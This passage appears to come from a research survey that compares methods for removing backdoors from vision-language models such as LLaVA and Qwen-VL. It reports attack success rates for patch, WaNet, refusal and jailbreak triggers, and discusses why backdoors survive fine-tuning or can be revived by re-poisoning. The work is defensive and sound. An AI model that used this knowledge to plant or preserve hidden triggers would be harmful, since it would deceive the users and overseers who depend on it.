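The most favourable results for the older methods come from *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). It tested the same six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B captioning, also with the backdoor in the connector. Fine-tuning reduced ASR to 0–4.2%, and NAD, which none of the other three studies ran, reduced it to 0–4.6%. The paper measured ASR with a compression method that discards most visual tokens to save computation. Compression cannot explain the low figures, because unrepaired models had an ASR of at least 99% under the same compression. However, the comparison lists only ASR for the repaired models, and given the collapses on Qwen3-VL, a low ASR is hard to interpret without a utility score.

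In three tests of the patch trigger on LLaVA captioning, attack success rates after fine-tuning the connector were 98.4%, 99.4% and 0%. These results probably differ partly because the backdoored models differed before repair. Yang and colleagues' Qwen3-VL models had CIDEr scores between 66 and 79 before repair, except for the one attacked with VLOOD, which was badly damaged. Liu and colleagues' models scored between 122 and 128. When Liu and colleagues reset the whole connector to its original weights, the score fell to 68.8. So Yang and colleagues' backdoored models captioned about as well as the untouched public model, while Liu and colleagues' had thoroughly learned COCO's short style. Yang and colleagues also attribute their low scores to long captions.

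Poisoning rates also differed, but they don't easily explain the results. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* uses a 5% rate for its own attack, lower than the 10% or more that Yang and colleagues used. On classifiers, fine-tuning was less effective at lower poisoning rates. If the six older attacks also used 5%, the results here show the opposite pattern, with fine-tuning more effective at the lower rate.

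### Pruning

Zeroing half of all the weights was the only baseline in Wei and colleagues' study that weakened backdoors of every kind. It reduced the average ASR over the 36 settings to about 19% (41% on LLaVA, 11% on Qwen2-VL and 5% on Qwen2.5-VL). VQA accuracy fell by 9.4 to 13.1 points on average, depending on the model. Captioning quality fell more, with average CIDEr dropping from 86.6 to 55.2 on LLaVA, from 111.1 to 20.2 on Qwen2-VL and from 81.9 to 20.5 on Qwen2.5-VL.

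Some of the drop in ASR could be a side effect of general damage, since a model that can hardly write a caption might also be unable to write the attacker's sentence. But damage alone does not reliably disable a backdoor. Quantization reduced Qwen2-VL's average CIDEr to 4.5 and its VQA accuracy from 79.5% to about 44%, yet the average ASR was still 80%. Quantization did much less harm to the other two models and removed even less of the backdoor.

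Fine-Pruning fine-tunes the model after pruning to restore the lost utility, but this also removes much of the protection. In Wei and colleagues' tests, its average attack success rate (ASR) was 53.7% for image triggers and 94.8% for text and combined triggers. The consistency method did about as badly, with an ASR of 61% for image triggers and nearly 100% for the others.

Wei and colleagues also tested the two halves of the combined trigger separately after each repair. On Qwen2-VL, after Fine-Pruning, the word alone forced a refusal in 28% of cases, the patch alone in none, and the two together in 85.2%. A tester who tried only one half at a time would have badly underestimated how well the backdoor still worked.

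Yang and colleagues' version of Fine-Pruning is closer to the original. It prunes as many of the connector's neurons as it can, between 10% and 95%, while clean utility stays within 2.5% of its starting value. The results vary with no obvious order:

- On LLaVA captioning it cut the patch's ASR to 0.6% but left WaNet at 52.3%. On Qwen3-VL captioning it left the patch at 96.9% and cut WaNet to 1.2%.
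- On LLaVA it left ISSBA at 17.0% when the task was captioning and at 89.5% when the task was VQA.

*CBV* (2026) reports that Fine-Pruning also failed against an attack that makes a model describe people as dogs. Pruning at rates up to 10% did not affect the backdoor, although the model's ordinary performance had already begun to fall.

ANP, which prunes neurons that are fragile under small weight changes, was the slowest baseline. On LLaVA captioning, it took 2.6 hours on two GPUs against the patch attack and left an ASR of 74.2%. On LLaVA VQA, it cut ISSBA's ASR to 0.2% but also reduced accuracy from 66.4% to 18.0%. On Qwen3-VL captioning, it did not change the ASR for any of the six attacks.

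The settings may partly explain the poor results. Yang and colleagues let ANP perturb the weights by at most 0.012, whereas the classifier experiments used limits as high as 0.4, and even their results depended heavily on the settings. ANP did better in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, leaving attack success rates between 0% and 47% on LLaVA.

CLP, which deletes channels with unusually large weights, also failed on Qwen3-VL. The attack success rate stayed above 93% for every attack on both captioning and VQA. On LLaVA captioning, the rate after CLP ranged from 1.0% for VLOOD to 59.8% for the patch attack.

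### Deleting channels or resetting them

CLP's figure against the patch on LLaVA captioning is 59.8%, while Liu and colleagues report 0.08% for the same model, task and kind of trigger. Both methods start from the basic idea of ranking channels by the size of their weights, but their repairs are quite different.

Yang and colleagues deleted every channel whose norm was more than one standard deviation above its layer's mean. If the norms roughly followed a bell curve, that would be about 16% of the channels. Instead of using a threshold, Liu and colleagues selected a fixed share of each layer's channels, those with the largest norms, and copied the original weights and biases back into them. They recommend a share of 30%. The comparison with their own method is fair because both reset the same number of channels, but it no longer tests CLP as its inventors designed it. CLP was attractive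 because it needed only the suspect model, while the modified version also needs the original weights.

Liu and colleagues compared deleting channels with resetting them on Qwen3-VL captioning, using channels that their own method had selected. Deletion brought the ASR to 0% for all four attacks tested, while resetting left it at up to 1.7%. But deletion lowered CIDEr to between 97 and 118, while the reset models scored between 123 and 126. Because resetting does less damage to captioning, a defender can treat many more channels. The gap between 59.8% and 0.08% therefore probably comes at least as much from the number of channels treated as from how each one was treated. The two teams also trained their backdoors separately, and no test isolates the effect of that difference.

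Liu and colleagues included a control that shows how much the original weights contribute. They reset randomly chosen channels, the same number in each layer. On LLaVA captioning, this left only 0.66% of the patch attack and an average of 13% over the six attacks, and CIDEr rose for five of the six. A defender who has the original weights can therefore remove much of a LLaVA backdoor without knowing where it is.

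Any method that resets channels should have to beat this control. On LLaVA, Fine-Pruning's rule mostly did not, averaging 14% for captioning even after some retraining of the other channels. CLP's rule did beat the control there, with an average of 3%.

Random resets worked less well for captioning on Qwen3-VL, where they left 53.5% for the patch, 67.8% for TrojVLM and an average of 41%. Qwen3-VL's connector has four separate parts that feed different layers of the language model, and a backdoor spread over all of them may survive the reset of a random share. But random resets left an average of only 8% for VQA on the same model, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation. In those VQA tests, Fine-Pruning's rule did better than random resets against all six attacks, leaving an average of 3%, although the retraining may explain part of the improvement. CLP's rule did worse than random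 resets against all six, leaving an average of 13%, so unusually large weights are not a reliable sign of the backdoor in that connector.

These resets also sometimes reduced accuracy. VLOOD had already lowered LLaVA's VQA accuracy to 41.6%, and resetting random channels lowered it further to 24.9%.

### The missing test of trigger reconstruction

None of the three studies ran Neural Cleanse, though all three cite it. Wei and colleagues argue that methods of this kind do not readily transfer to models with billions of weights and open-ended output. This is plausible, since such a model has no list of labels to search, but they did not test it.

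*CBV* tested TIJO, which reconstructs triggers in both the image and the text, and found that it detected only about 30% of the backdoors. *CBV* attributes this failure to the complexity of its trigger, a computed perturbation rather than a plain patch, so the result doesn't show that reconstruction would miss a 30-by-30-pixel patch. *CBV* also evaluated Neural Cleanse and concludes that existing defences do not stop its attack. However, *CBV* is an attack paper, and a defence that fails against one purpose-built trigger may still work against simpler ones. For the common attacks in the three repair studies, the claim that trigger reconstruction fails on multimodal models still rests mainly on argument.

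### What a failed repair looks like

In the most common failure in these studies, the backdoor survives while utility stays intact or even improves. A practitioner who doesn't have the trigger can't detect this failure. Wei and colleagues applied the same repairs to models that never had a backdoor, and fine-tuning raised clean LLaVA's CIDEr by 14.0 points. A similar rise in a suspect model shows that its captions have moved closer to the reference style, but not whether the backdoor is gone.

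In the other main kind of failure, the model loses both the backdoor and its usefulness, as Qwen3-VL did when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it for VQA. A short test on clean questions would reveal this if it covered the right task. Pruning left Qwen2-VL with 70% VQA accuracy but almost no ability to write a caption, so a defender who checked only VQA would have seen a moderate loss.

A defense can also ruin a model without removing its backdoor. When Yang and colleagues ran ANP on the LLaVA model poisoned with VLOOD for VQA, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 0.1%, and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time.

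A repair can lower ASR and preserve caption quality but still be easy to undo. In Yang and colleagues' captioning tests on LLaVA, Fine-Pruning cut the patch backdoor's ASR to 0.6% with no loss of CIDEr, the best baseline result for that trigger. But when they fine-tuned the repaired model on poisoned data, as few as 50 examples brought back a high ASR. The same happened to the model repaired with CLP. Planting the backdoor had originally taken about 300 poisoned examples.

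## Why the classifier methods fail

Researchers have offered several explanations for these failures. A language model has no list of labels to search. Fine-tuning on clean data may barely change the weights that the backdoor uses. The backdoor may span several layers. Pruning may break the match between image features and language. No single explanation covers every method, and some explanations apply equally well to image classifiers.

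### No list of labels

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every label. LLaVA-1.5 writes its answers from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so an attacker's phrase of only six tokens is one of

$$32{,}000^6 \approx 1.07 \times 10^{27}$$

possibilities. At one search per second, trying them all would take about $3 \times 10^{19}$ years, and the defender doesn't know the length of the phrase either.

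But the number of possible target phrases only rules out a search that lists them all. Neural Cleanse follows the gradient from a starting patch instead of trying every possible patch, and a defender could search for the target phrase the same way. Suppose each of the six positions holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The search then adjusts 6 × 32,000 = 192,000 numbers along with the trigger, which is a large but ordinary problem for gradient descent. A defender could also search without specifying a target, by looking for one small change that makes the model give the same answer to many different images. Some scanners for text-only language models already avoid listing whole phrases.

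The comparison between labels is harder to replace. In the ten-class example, a 15-pixel trigger for "frog" looked suspicious because the other labels needed about 65 pixels, but free text has no natural set of other outputs to compare with. A stock apology is probably easy to elicit from any chat model, so a small trigger for it would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

The missing list also doesn't explain why fine-tuning and pruning failed in the three repair studies, because neither method involves finding a target.

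### CLIP, where a list exists

CLIP, the source of LLaVA's vision encoder, can be used to check how much the list of classes matters. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained to place matching images and captions close together in a shared space. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a prompt such as "a photo of a mushroom" for each class, and CLIP picks the prompt whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, but a defender can write down the ones they care about.

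Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, found the attacker's target without searching class by class. They computed one perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, added it to every image, and looked for the class that gained most:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{y}\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big),$$

where $P_{\text{clean}}$ and $P_{\text{adv}}$ are the shares of images assigned to each class before and after. In a model with a backdoor for "mushroom", that class gained about 97 percentage points. The runner-up was "agaric", a kind of mushroom, with about 2. The search for any misclassification had ended up in the shortcut that the attacker built.

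Sun and colleagues then reconstructed a trigger for that one class and retrained a small group of neurons to respond the same way with and without it. The reconstructed triggers worked on 76% to 91% of images, depending on the attack. After retraining with them, the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks was 0.1%. It was 53.2% when Sun and colleagues retrained with the first perturbation instead, even though that perturbation had revealed the target class.

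Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, left CLIP's weights unchanged and learned a new text prompt for each class. They perturbed each clean image towards its most likely wrong class, which stood in for the attacker's target, and trained the prompts to classify the perturbed image correctly. Across seven attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 85.17% to 0.39%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 58.9%.

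The table shows results against BadCLIP, an attack built specifically for CLIP, on ImageNet.

| Study | Repair | ASR before → after (%) | Clean accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 98.4 → 86.0 | 58.3 → 54.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | InverTune | 98.4 → 0.5 | 58.3 → 55.3 |
| Kong and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 98.8 → 95.7 | 58.7 → 58.5 |
| Kong and colleagues | Neural Antidote | 98.8 → 0.5 | 58.7 → 59.2 |

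*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a third method, which reduced the success rate of advanced multimodal attacks from 89.70% to 2.76%. It trains a few extra vectors inside the image encoder, equal to 0.27% of CLIP's parameters. One loss term rewards correct classification, while another pushes the internal features away from those the suspect model computed. The model keeps the features that help with classification and tends to lose the others, including the trigger's.

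Ordinary fine-tuning failed against BadCLIP even though the classes were known, so the lack of a list of classes can't be the general reason fine-tuning fails. But all three successful methods rely on such a list, which limits their use for a multimodal language model. LLaVA keeps CLIP's image encoder but discards its text encoder, so it couldn't use the prompts from *Neural Antidote*. The third method discards features that don't help with a known set of classes, but an assistant that must answer any question could need almost any feature. The first step of *InverTune* looks easier to adapt, since a tester could count repeated sentences instead of classes. None of the three multimodal repair studies tried this.

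### Too many weights for too little data

Kong and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning fails because the clean set is too small for a model with so many parameters. The CLIP results give this some support. Kong and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both tested fine-tuning against BadCLIP, on the same network and with "banana" as the target. Fine-tuning on 16,000 clean images left an ASR of 95.7% in Kong and colleagues' tests, while fine-tuning on about 500,000 left 83.1% in Sun and colleagues' tests. More data helped, but even with about 30 times as much, the attack still succeeded most of the time.

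The explanation fits even less well when the backdoor is confined to the connector. LLaVA-1.5's connector has two weight matrices (1,024 by 4,096 and 4,096 by 4,096) with about 21 million weights in total, only twice as many as ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the connector on 1,000 clean examples, and 98.4% of the patch attack remained.

### Direction hijacking

Yang and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, based on what fine-tuning changed. For each weight matrix in the connector, they subtracted the original weights from the received ones and applied singular value decomposition to the difference:

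$$\Delta W = W_{\text{bd}} - W_{\text{pre}} = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

This splits the weight update into simple parts. Given an input $x$, part $i$ measures how much of $x$ lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies that by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ account for most of what fine-tuning did.

Yang and colleagues then did the same for a model fine-tuned only on clean data and compared the leading $k$ directions of the two updates. If the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$ are those directions, the singular values of $V_A^\top V_B$ equal $\cos\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. For example, the floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0°. Their second is 90° because the wall's vertical direction is perpendicular to the floor.

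With $k=5$ on LLaVA-1.5-7B, most angles were below 30° for all six attacks, but one was consistently above 70°. The singular values were almost the same as in the clean model. Backdoor training had apparently turned a direction or two away from the task and towards the trigger, without making the update larger or more complex. Yang and colleagues call this "direction hijacking".

They tested this by removing the odd directions from the update and leaving everything else in place. For this test they used $k=10$ and treated any angle above 50° as hijacked, which selected between three and seven directions depending on the attack. The ASR fell to 0% for all six attacks. As controls, they removed the same number of directions at random from the leading ones, or removed the directions best aligned with the clean update. For the patch trigger, the results on captioning were:

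| Directions removed | Share of the update's energy | ASR (%) | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4 | 121.5 |
| Three hijacked | 3.4% | 0 | 125.9 |
| Three at random (average of five draws) | 3.5% | 70.7 | 124.3 |
| Three best aligned | 15.4% | 83.8 | 112.7 |

Removing 3.4% of the energy (the sum of squared entries) in the right place eliminated the backdoor, but removing 15.4% elsewhere mostly damaged the captions. The random draws ranged from complete success to complete failure, as expected if the outcome depends on which directions are removed.

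The controls were less clear-cut for WaNet and ISSBA, where removing the best-aligned directions also brought the ASR to 0%, though with worse captions. When Yang and colleagues kept only the hijacked directions of the update, the ASR was low, so these directions are necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient. A large angle doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because the same rule also selected some directions in models that had never been poisoned.

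A little algebra suggests why clean fine-tuning would leave such directions in place. For a layer that computes $Wx$, the gradient of the loss on one input has the form $g x^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The effect of a gradient step on a direction $d$ is proportional to

$$(g x^\top)\, d = g\,(x \cdot d).$$

If clean inputs have almost no component along $d$, then $x \cdot d$ is close to zero and training barely changes how the layer responds to $d$. Fine-Pruning reported an all-or-nothing form of this problem in classifiers, where a neuron inactive on every clean image received no gradient. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned with the AdamW optimiser, which rescales gradients, so the argument holds only roughly in their tests.

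It also predicts that clean fine-tuning should rarely work, but sometimes it does work. Liu and colleagues used it to remove the Blended and WaNet backdoors completely from LLaVA's captioning model without hurting its captions. In their models, those backdoors may lie in directions that clean images also use, but Liu and colleagues did not measure the angles.

### Does the surviving energy matter?

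To check whether older repairs remove the hijacked directions, Yang and colleagues measured how much of the update along them survived:

$$r = \frac{\sum_l \big\|\Delta W'^{(l)} D^{(l)}\big\|_F^2}{\sum_l \big\|\Delta W^{(l)} D^{(l)}\big\|_F^2},$$

where $\Delta W$ and $\Delta W'$ are the updates before and after repair, the columns of $D$ are the hijacked directions, and the sum runs over layers. A value of 1 means that the repair removed nothing on balance. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and CLP all scored at least 0.93. A projection that removes the directions outright scored at most 0.17.

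Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the older methods do not reach the source of the backdoor. But the share of energy a method keeps does not predict which backdoors survive. Fine-Pruning kept at least 93% of the energy and still cut the patch attack's success rate on LLaVA captioning to 0.59%. CLP cut VLOOD's success rate to 0.98% on the same task.

The mismatch has at least two causes. First, the backdoor also depends on the directions around the hijacked ones, so a repair can disable it by changing those. Second, the ratio is harder to interpret for pruned models than for fine-tuned ones. Deleting a neuron sets its row of $W$ to zero, so its row of $W - W_{\text{pre}}$ becomes the negative of its original weights. If those weights are larger than the update, as they usually are after fine-tuning, $r$ can stay high or even rise though the deleted neuron no longer has any effect.

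The random resets by Liu and colleagues also suggest that a backdoor can stop working while most of its energy remains. Resetting a channel to its original weights removes its whole row from the update. At their recommended share of 30%, a random choice would remove about 30% of the energy along any direction and leave $r$ near 0.7. On LLaVA captioning, this was enough to reduce the patch attack's success rate to 0.66%.

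### Re-poisoning repaired models

The leftover energy could make the backdoor easier to restore if someone trains the model again. Yang and colleagues re-poisoned repaired models with the patch attack or TrojVLM. Fifty examples were enough to restore a high ASR in models repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP, but the ASR rose much more slowly in the model whose hijacked directions they had projected out.

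The CLP result is weaker evidence than it appears, because CLP had left an ASR of 60% for the patch attack and 51% for TrojVLM, so both backdoors still worked more than half the time before any attempt to revive them. Fine-Pruning is the better test because it had cut the ASRs of the two attacks to 0.6% and 3.7%.

Even so, the comparison lacks a model that was never poisoned, so it is unclear whether the 50 examples revived the old backdoor or planted a new one. About 300 poisoned examples planted the original backdoor, but they were mixed with about 2,700 clean ones, so the figures of 50 and 300 are not directly comparable. In the equivalent experiment on classifiers, clean models did not pick up the backdoor, which makes a surviving trace of the old one the more likely explanation here too.

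### Several layers at once

The original Fine-Pruning looks for backdoor neurons only in the last convolutional layer. This would not be enough if a backdoor in a multimodal model occupies several layers, so Liu and colleagues tested whether it does. Each of the four parts of Qwen3-VL's connector contains two linear layers. They reset suspicious channels in the first layer of every part, the second, or both. The table shows the ASR that remained on captioning.

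| Attack | First layers only | Second layers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.5% | 67.0% | 0.9% |
| TrojVLM | 89.3% | 64.1% | 0.3% |
| Blended | 82.7% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 84.1% | 31.3% | 0.04% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is distributed across the connector. The test supports this, but resetting both groups also resets more channels in total, and in a separate experiment the attack success rate fell as more channels were reset. A fairer comparison would reset the same total number of channels whether in one group or both. The second layers matter more than the first in every row, so the backdoor isn't spread evenly.

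The spread of a backdoor across layers can't explain why ANP or CLP fails, since both examine every layer they can change. It is a better argument against repairing only the connector when the attacker had access to the rest of the model. *BackdoorVLM* planted almost perfect refusal backdoors by training only the vision encoder or only the language model, and resetting the connector would not undo those changes.

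### Damage to the link between image and text

Liu and colleagues argue that pruning can disrupt how the connector translates image features for the language model. Each output channel of the connector's last layer supplies one coordinate of every visual token, so pruning a channel sets that coordinate to zero throughout. The language model was not trained on such tokens, and it cannot adapt to them if its weights are frozen.

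The comparison of deletion and resetting fits this account. Both removed the backdoor, but deleting the same channels hurt captions more, so the extra damage came from replacing weights with zeros instead of their original values. This damage doesn't itself help the backdoor survive, and it hinders removal only indirectly, by forcing a defender to prune less.

Wei and colleagues zeroed half of the model's weights and reported much larger losses, which may have another cause. Their pruned Qwen2-VL still scored about 70% on visual question answering (VQA) but could hardly write a caption. If the link between image and text had broken, the model should have struggled with questions about images too. Pruning seems more likely to have damaged its ability to write a full caption, although some VQA questions can be guessed without the image. Testing the model on text-only tasks would help distinguish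 the two kinds of damage, but none of the three studies included such a test.

Wei and colleagues' results also suggest that general damage to a model can hide a backdoor. With a sentence trigger and forced refusal on Qwen2-VL, pruning cut the ASR from 100% to 9.2%. Fine-tuning the pruned model on 100 clean examples, none of which contained the trigger, brought the ASR back to 100%. For the rare-word refusal backdoor on LLaVA, the ASR also rose, from 24.4% after pruning to 94.8% after fine-tuning, while VQA accuracy recovered from 58.8% to 73.1%. Pruning had impaired abilities that the backdoor shared with normal behaviour, so restoring normal behaviour also restored the backdoor.

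Fine-tuning a pruned model to restore its performance did not always raise the attack success rate (ASR). For the patch on LLaVA with inserted content, the ASR was 53.2% after pruning and 0% after fine-tuning. Still, a defender cannot assume that a low ASR after pruning will remain low after fine-tuning.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

Much of this is not specific to multimodal models. In 2018, fine-tuning left 92% of a backdoor intact in a traffic-sign detector. Direction hijacking also appears to occur in classifiers. When Yang and colleagues applied their projection to a CLIP model with a patch backdoor for ImageNet classification, the attack success rate fell from 95.29% to 0%, and accuracy stayed at about 71%.

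ANP, one of the classifier methods, assumes that backdoored networks are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights, and this assumption also held for LLaVA's connector. Liu and colleagues tested it with 64 clean examples from each of two tasks, searching for the small proportional weight changes that raised the loss most. In both tasks, the loss rose more in connectors with a patch, Blended or TrojVLM backdoor than in a clean one, and the gap appeared as the permitted change grew.

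So ANP's failures in Yang and colleagues' tests do not show that the fragility signal is absent. Their small perturbation limit of 0.012 is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues left an ASR of at most 1.7% in all 24 settings with a limit of 0.016. They selected channels by fragility and reset them to the original weights. The two procedures differ in other ways, including how they score channels and how many they change. But if ANP found a useful signal and then chose poorly what to delete, it would produce the results that Yang and colleagues saw.

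Unlike the classifiers, a multimodal language model also takes text input. Text reaches the language model without passing through the connector, so a backdoor with a text trigger normally has to be in the language model. Repairing only the connector would then miss it. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested text triggers. Wei and colleagues did, and found that fine-tuning barely weakened them.

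It is not settled why text backdoors resist fine-tuning so well. The clean set never contains the rare word, so training may never change how the model responds to it. But this doesn't readily explain why fine-tuning also left at least 98% of the sentence-trigger attack in all six settings, since that trigger consists of ordinary words. The failure of the consistency method that Wei and colleagues adapted from text-only models has a more concrete explanation. The method averages over all tokens, and the text makes up less than a tenth of them.

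## Repairing a model without its original weights

A defender who receives a checkpoint may not have the public weights it started from, or may be unable to confirm the supplier's account of them. Repair then has to start from the suspect model and a small set of clean data. Wei and colleagues designed RACER for this situation. It builds on CROW, a repair method for text-only language models, and the two papers share an author, Jun Sun. The consistency method that did so badly as a baseline in Wei and colleagues' tests was a close adaptation of CROW.

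### CROW's premise

A language model represents each token as a vector that every layer updates, and the vector a layer outputs is the token's hidden state at that layer. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024; not the Min who developed Feature Shift Tuning) starts from the premise that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, and that a triggered backdoor disrupts this smoothness. It attributes the disruption to overfitting, in which the model learns an abrupt exception from a few poisoned examples.

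Layer-wise inconsistency measures how smooth the change is. For token $t$ with hidden state $H_t^{(l)}$ at layer $l$, it is

$$I_t^{(l)} = 1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l+1)}\big).$$

The value is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are 60° apart and 1 if they are at right angles.

CROW fine-tunes the suspect model on 100 clean examples, using the ordinary language-modelling loss plus a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, on inconsistency averaged over all tokens and layers. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so CROW first shifts the input vectors slightly in the direction that raises inconsistency, then applies the penalty to the shifted input. A model that stays consistent under this disturbance may also stay consistent when the real trigger appears. Against a rare-word refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, adding the shift to the penalty lowered the attack success rate (ASR)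 from 49.0% to 19.6%.

In its own tests, CROW cut the average ASR of five refusal backdoors on Mistral-7B from 85.3% to 1.7%, and no repair took more than four minutes on one GPU. But Min and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5.5 for inserted content and 11 for forced refusal. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal can't choose $\alpha$ this way, and the choice matters. They report that raising $\alpha$ by 1 reduced the 19.6% above to less than 3%.

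Other groups got worse results:

- Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested CROW on six backdoors in each of two small text models. On Gemma-3-4B it cut the average ASR from 99.5% to 5.0%, but the model lost 14.8% of its benchmark performance. On Qwen3-4B it left 63.3%, with large differences between attacks. They used $\alpha = 5.5$ for refusal too, which may explain part of the failure.
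- Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested jailbreak backdoors, where the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. CROW's own paper did not test this kind of backdoor. On Llama-3.1-8B, CROW left an ASR between 76% and 91%, hardly lower than before the repair.
- *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored Llama-2-7B models scored well below the baseline on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after CROW.

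### Where the disturbance appears in a multimodal model

A multimodal model processes image and text in one sequence, so Wei and colleagues asked which part of the sequence a backdoor disturbs. They ran 250 pairs of inputs, with and without the trigger, through a backdoored model and measured how much the trigger raised inconsistency at each layer. They repeated this on a clean model as a control, because an unusual patch or word could change the hidden states even without a backdoor.

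They show two cases of forced refusal in detail, the noise patch on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the rare word on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The backdoored and clean models behaved much alike in the shallow and middle layers but diverged in the deeper ones. With the patch, almost all of the divergence came from visual tokens, and with the rare word it came from text tokens.

The finding about depth doesn't match CROW's. In CROW's tests on Llama-2-7B, the disturbance was strongest in the early and middle layers, and the largest gap was between the input vectors and the first layer. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the models, the attacks or the way each team compared them.

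The finding about location is also less certain for the patch than for the word. Wei and colleagues measured how much each part contributes to the average over the whole sequence. For the text tokens $\mathcal{T}$ in an input sequence $\mathcal{S}$, the contribution is

$$C_{\mathcal{T}}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} I_t^{(l)}.$$

Text makes up less than a tenth of LLaVA's input, so even a large disturbance in the text tokens would look close to zero on this scale. The patch may therefore disturb the text tokens too. The rare-word result does not have this problem, because the text tokens stood out despite their small share.

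### The token-count problem

The same arithmetic explains why a direct copy of CROW could miss text triggers. Suppose an input to LLaVA has 576 visual tokens and 40 text tokens. In a single average over all tokens, text has a weight of $40/616 \approx 6.5\%$. If a trigger raises the inconsistency of every text token by 0.2, a large increase, the average rises by only $0.2 \times 0.065 = 0.013$. The same increase in every visual token would raise the average by 0.187.

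RACER takes a separate mean for each part and adds them with chosen weights:

$$R^{(l)} = w_v\, m_v^{(l)} + w_t\, m_t^{(l)},$$

where $m_v^{(l)}$ and $m_t^{(l)}$ are the mean inconsistencies of the visual tokens and the text tokens at layer $l$. Wei and colleagues set $w_v = 1$ throughout, and $w_t = 4$ for LLaVA.

| How the tokens are combined | Effect of +0.2 in all text tokens | Effect of +0.2 in all visual tokens |
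|---|---|---|
| One average | 0.013 | 0.187 |
| Separate means, equal weights | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Separate means, text weight 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Under the last rule, one text token counts as much as 58 visual tokens. The length of the question no longer affects how much the text counts in total. On the Qwen models, the resolution of the image no longer affects it either.

It also means that a low score limits the text tokens' inconsistency more tightly. If training reduces the single average to 0.05, the text tokens can still have a mean inconsistency of 0.77 if the visual tokens are perfectly smooth. With RACER's weighted sum at 0.05, the text mean can be at most 0.0125.

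### How RACER works

RACER applies this measure only to a window of deep layers, which runs from a chosen starting layer to the end of the model. It then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(\theta) + \alpha \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} R(\theta, \delta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on clean answers. The perturbation $\delta$ may change each entry of the input vectors by at most $\varepsilon$, and $R$ is the average of $R^{(l)}$ over the window for the perturbed input. For each batch from the 100 clean examples, the procedure is:

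1. Convert the image and text into one sequence of vectors, and mark which positions are visual and which are text. On LLaVA the image always fills the same positions, and the Qwen models put markers around it.
2. Freeze the weights and start with $\delta = 0$. Compute how inconsistency in the deep layers depends on $\delta$, and move every entry by $\varepsilon/20$ in the direction that increases it. Do this 20 times.
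3. Fix $\delta$ and unfreeze the weights. Run the clean input to get the ordinary loss and the perturbed input to get the inconsistency.
4. Update the weights to reduce both.

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so step 2 searches for a substitute. The search can change both image and text vectors, so the defender doesn't have to guess where the trigger is. It also accounts for most of the extra computation over plain fine-tuning, since each batch needs 20 additional passes through the model, while CROW's search takes one step.

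Wei and colleagues support the method with a geometric argument. The angle between a token's hidden states at the two ends of the window cannot exceed the sum of the angles between neighbouring layers, so keeping every step small limits how far the trigger can turn the hidden state overall. But an inconsistency of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 8.1° per layer step, or 178° over the 22 steps in LLaVA's window, which excludes almost nothing. An inconsistency of 0.001 would give a more useful limit of about 56°.

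The training also covers only small changes to the existing input vectors, whereas a trigger word adds a new token and shifts the ones after it. The mathematics does not guarantee that a repair trained on small changes will also work against trigger words, so the case for RACER depends on its test results.

### Results

RACER reduced the average ASR across the 36 settings from 98.6% to 1.1%, and the ASR fell to zero in 32 of them. The table shows averages for each model before and after repair.

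| Model | ASR, inserted content (%) | ASR, forced refusal (%) | VQA accuracy (%) | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.1 → 6.4 | 99.3 → 0 | 70.9 → 70.7 | 86.6 → 90.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.5 → 0 | 97.1 → 0 | 79.5 → 77.7 | 111.1 → 106.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.5 → 0 | 100 → 0.1 | 79.0 → 78.9 | 81.9 → 86.6 |

Three of the four exceptions were on LLaVA with inserted content, where the attack success rate after RACER was 20.4% for Blended, 10.4% for the rare word and 7.6% for the combined trigger. The fourth was the patch on Qwen2.5-VL with forced refusal, at 0.4%, or one input in 250. An attacker can usually try more than once, so a backdoor that succeeds 20% of the time is still usable.

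Wei and colleagues also tested each half of the combined trigger separately after repair. Apart from the LLaVA exception, where the word alone still worked in 4.8% of cases, neither half worked on its own on any model.

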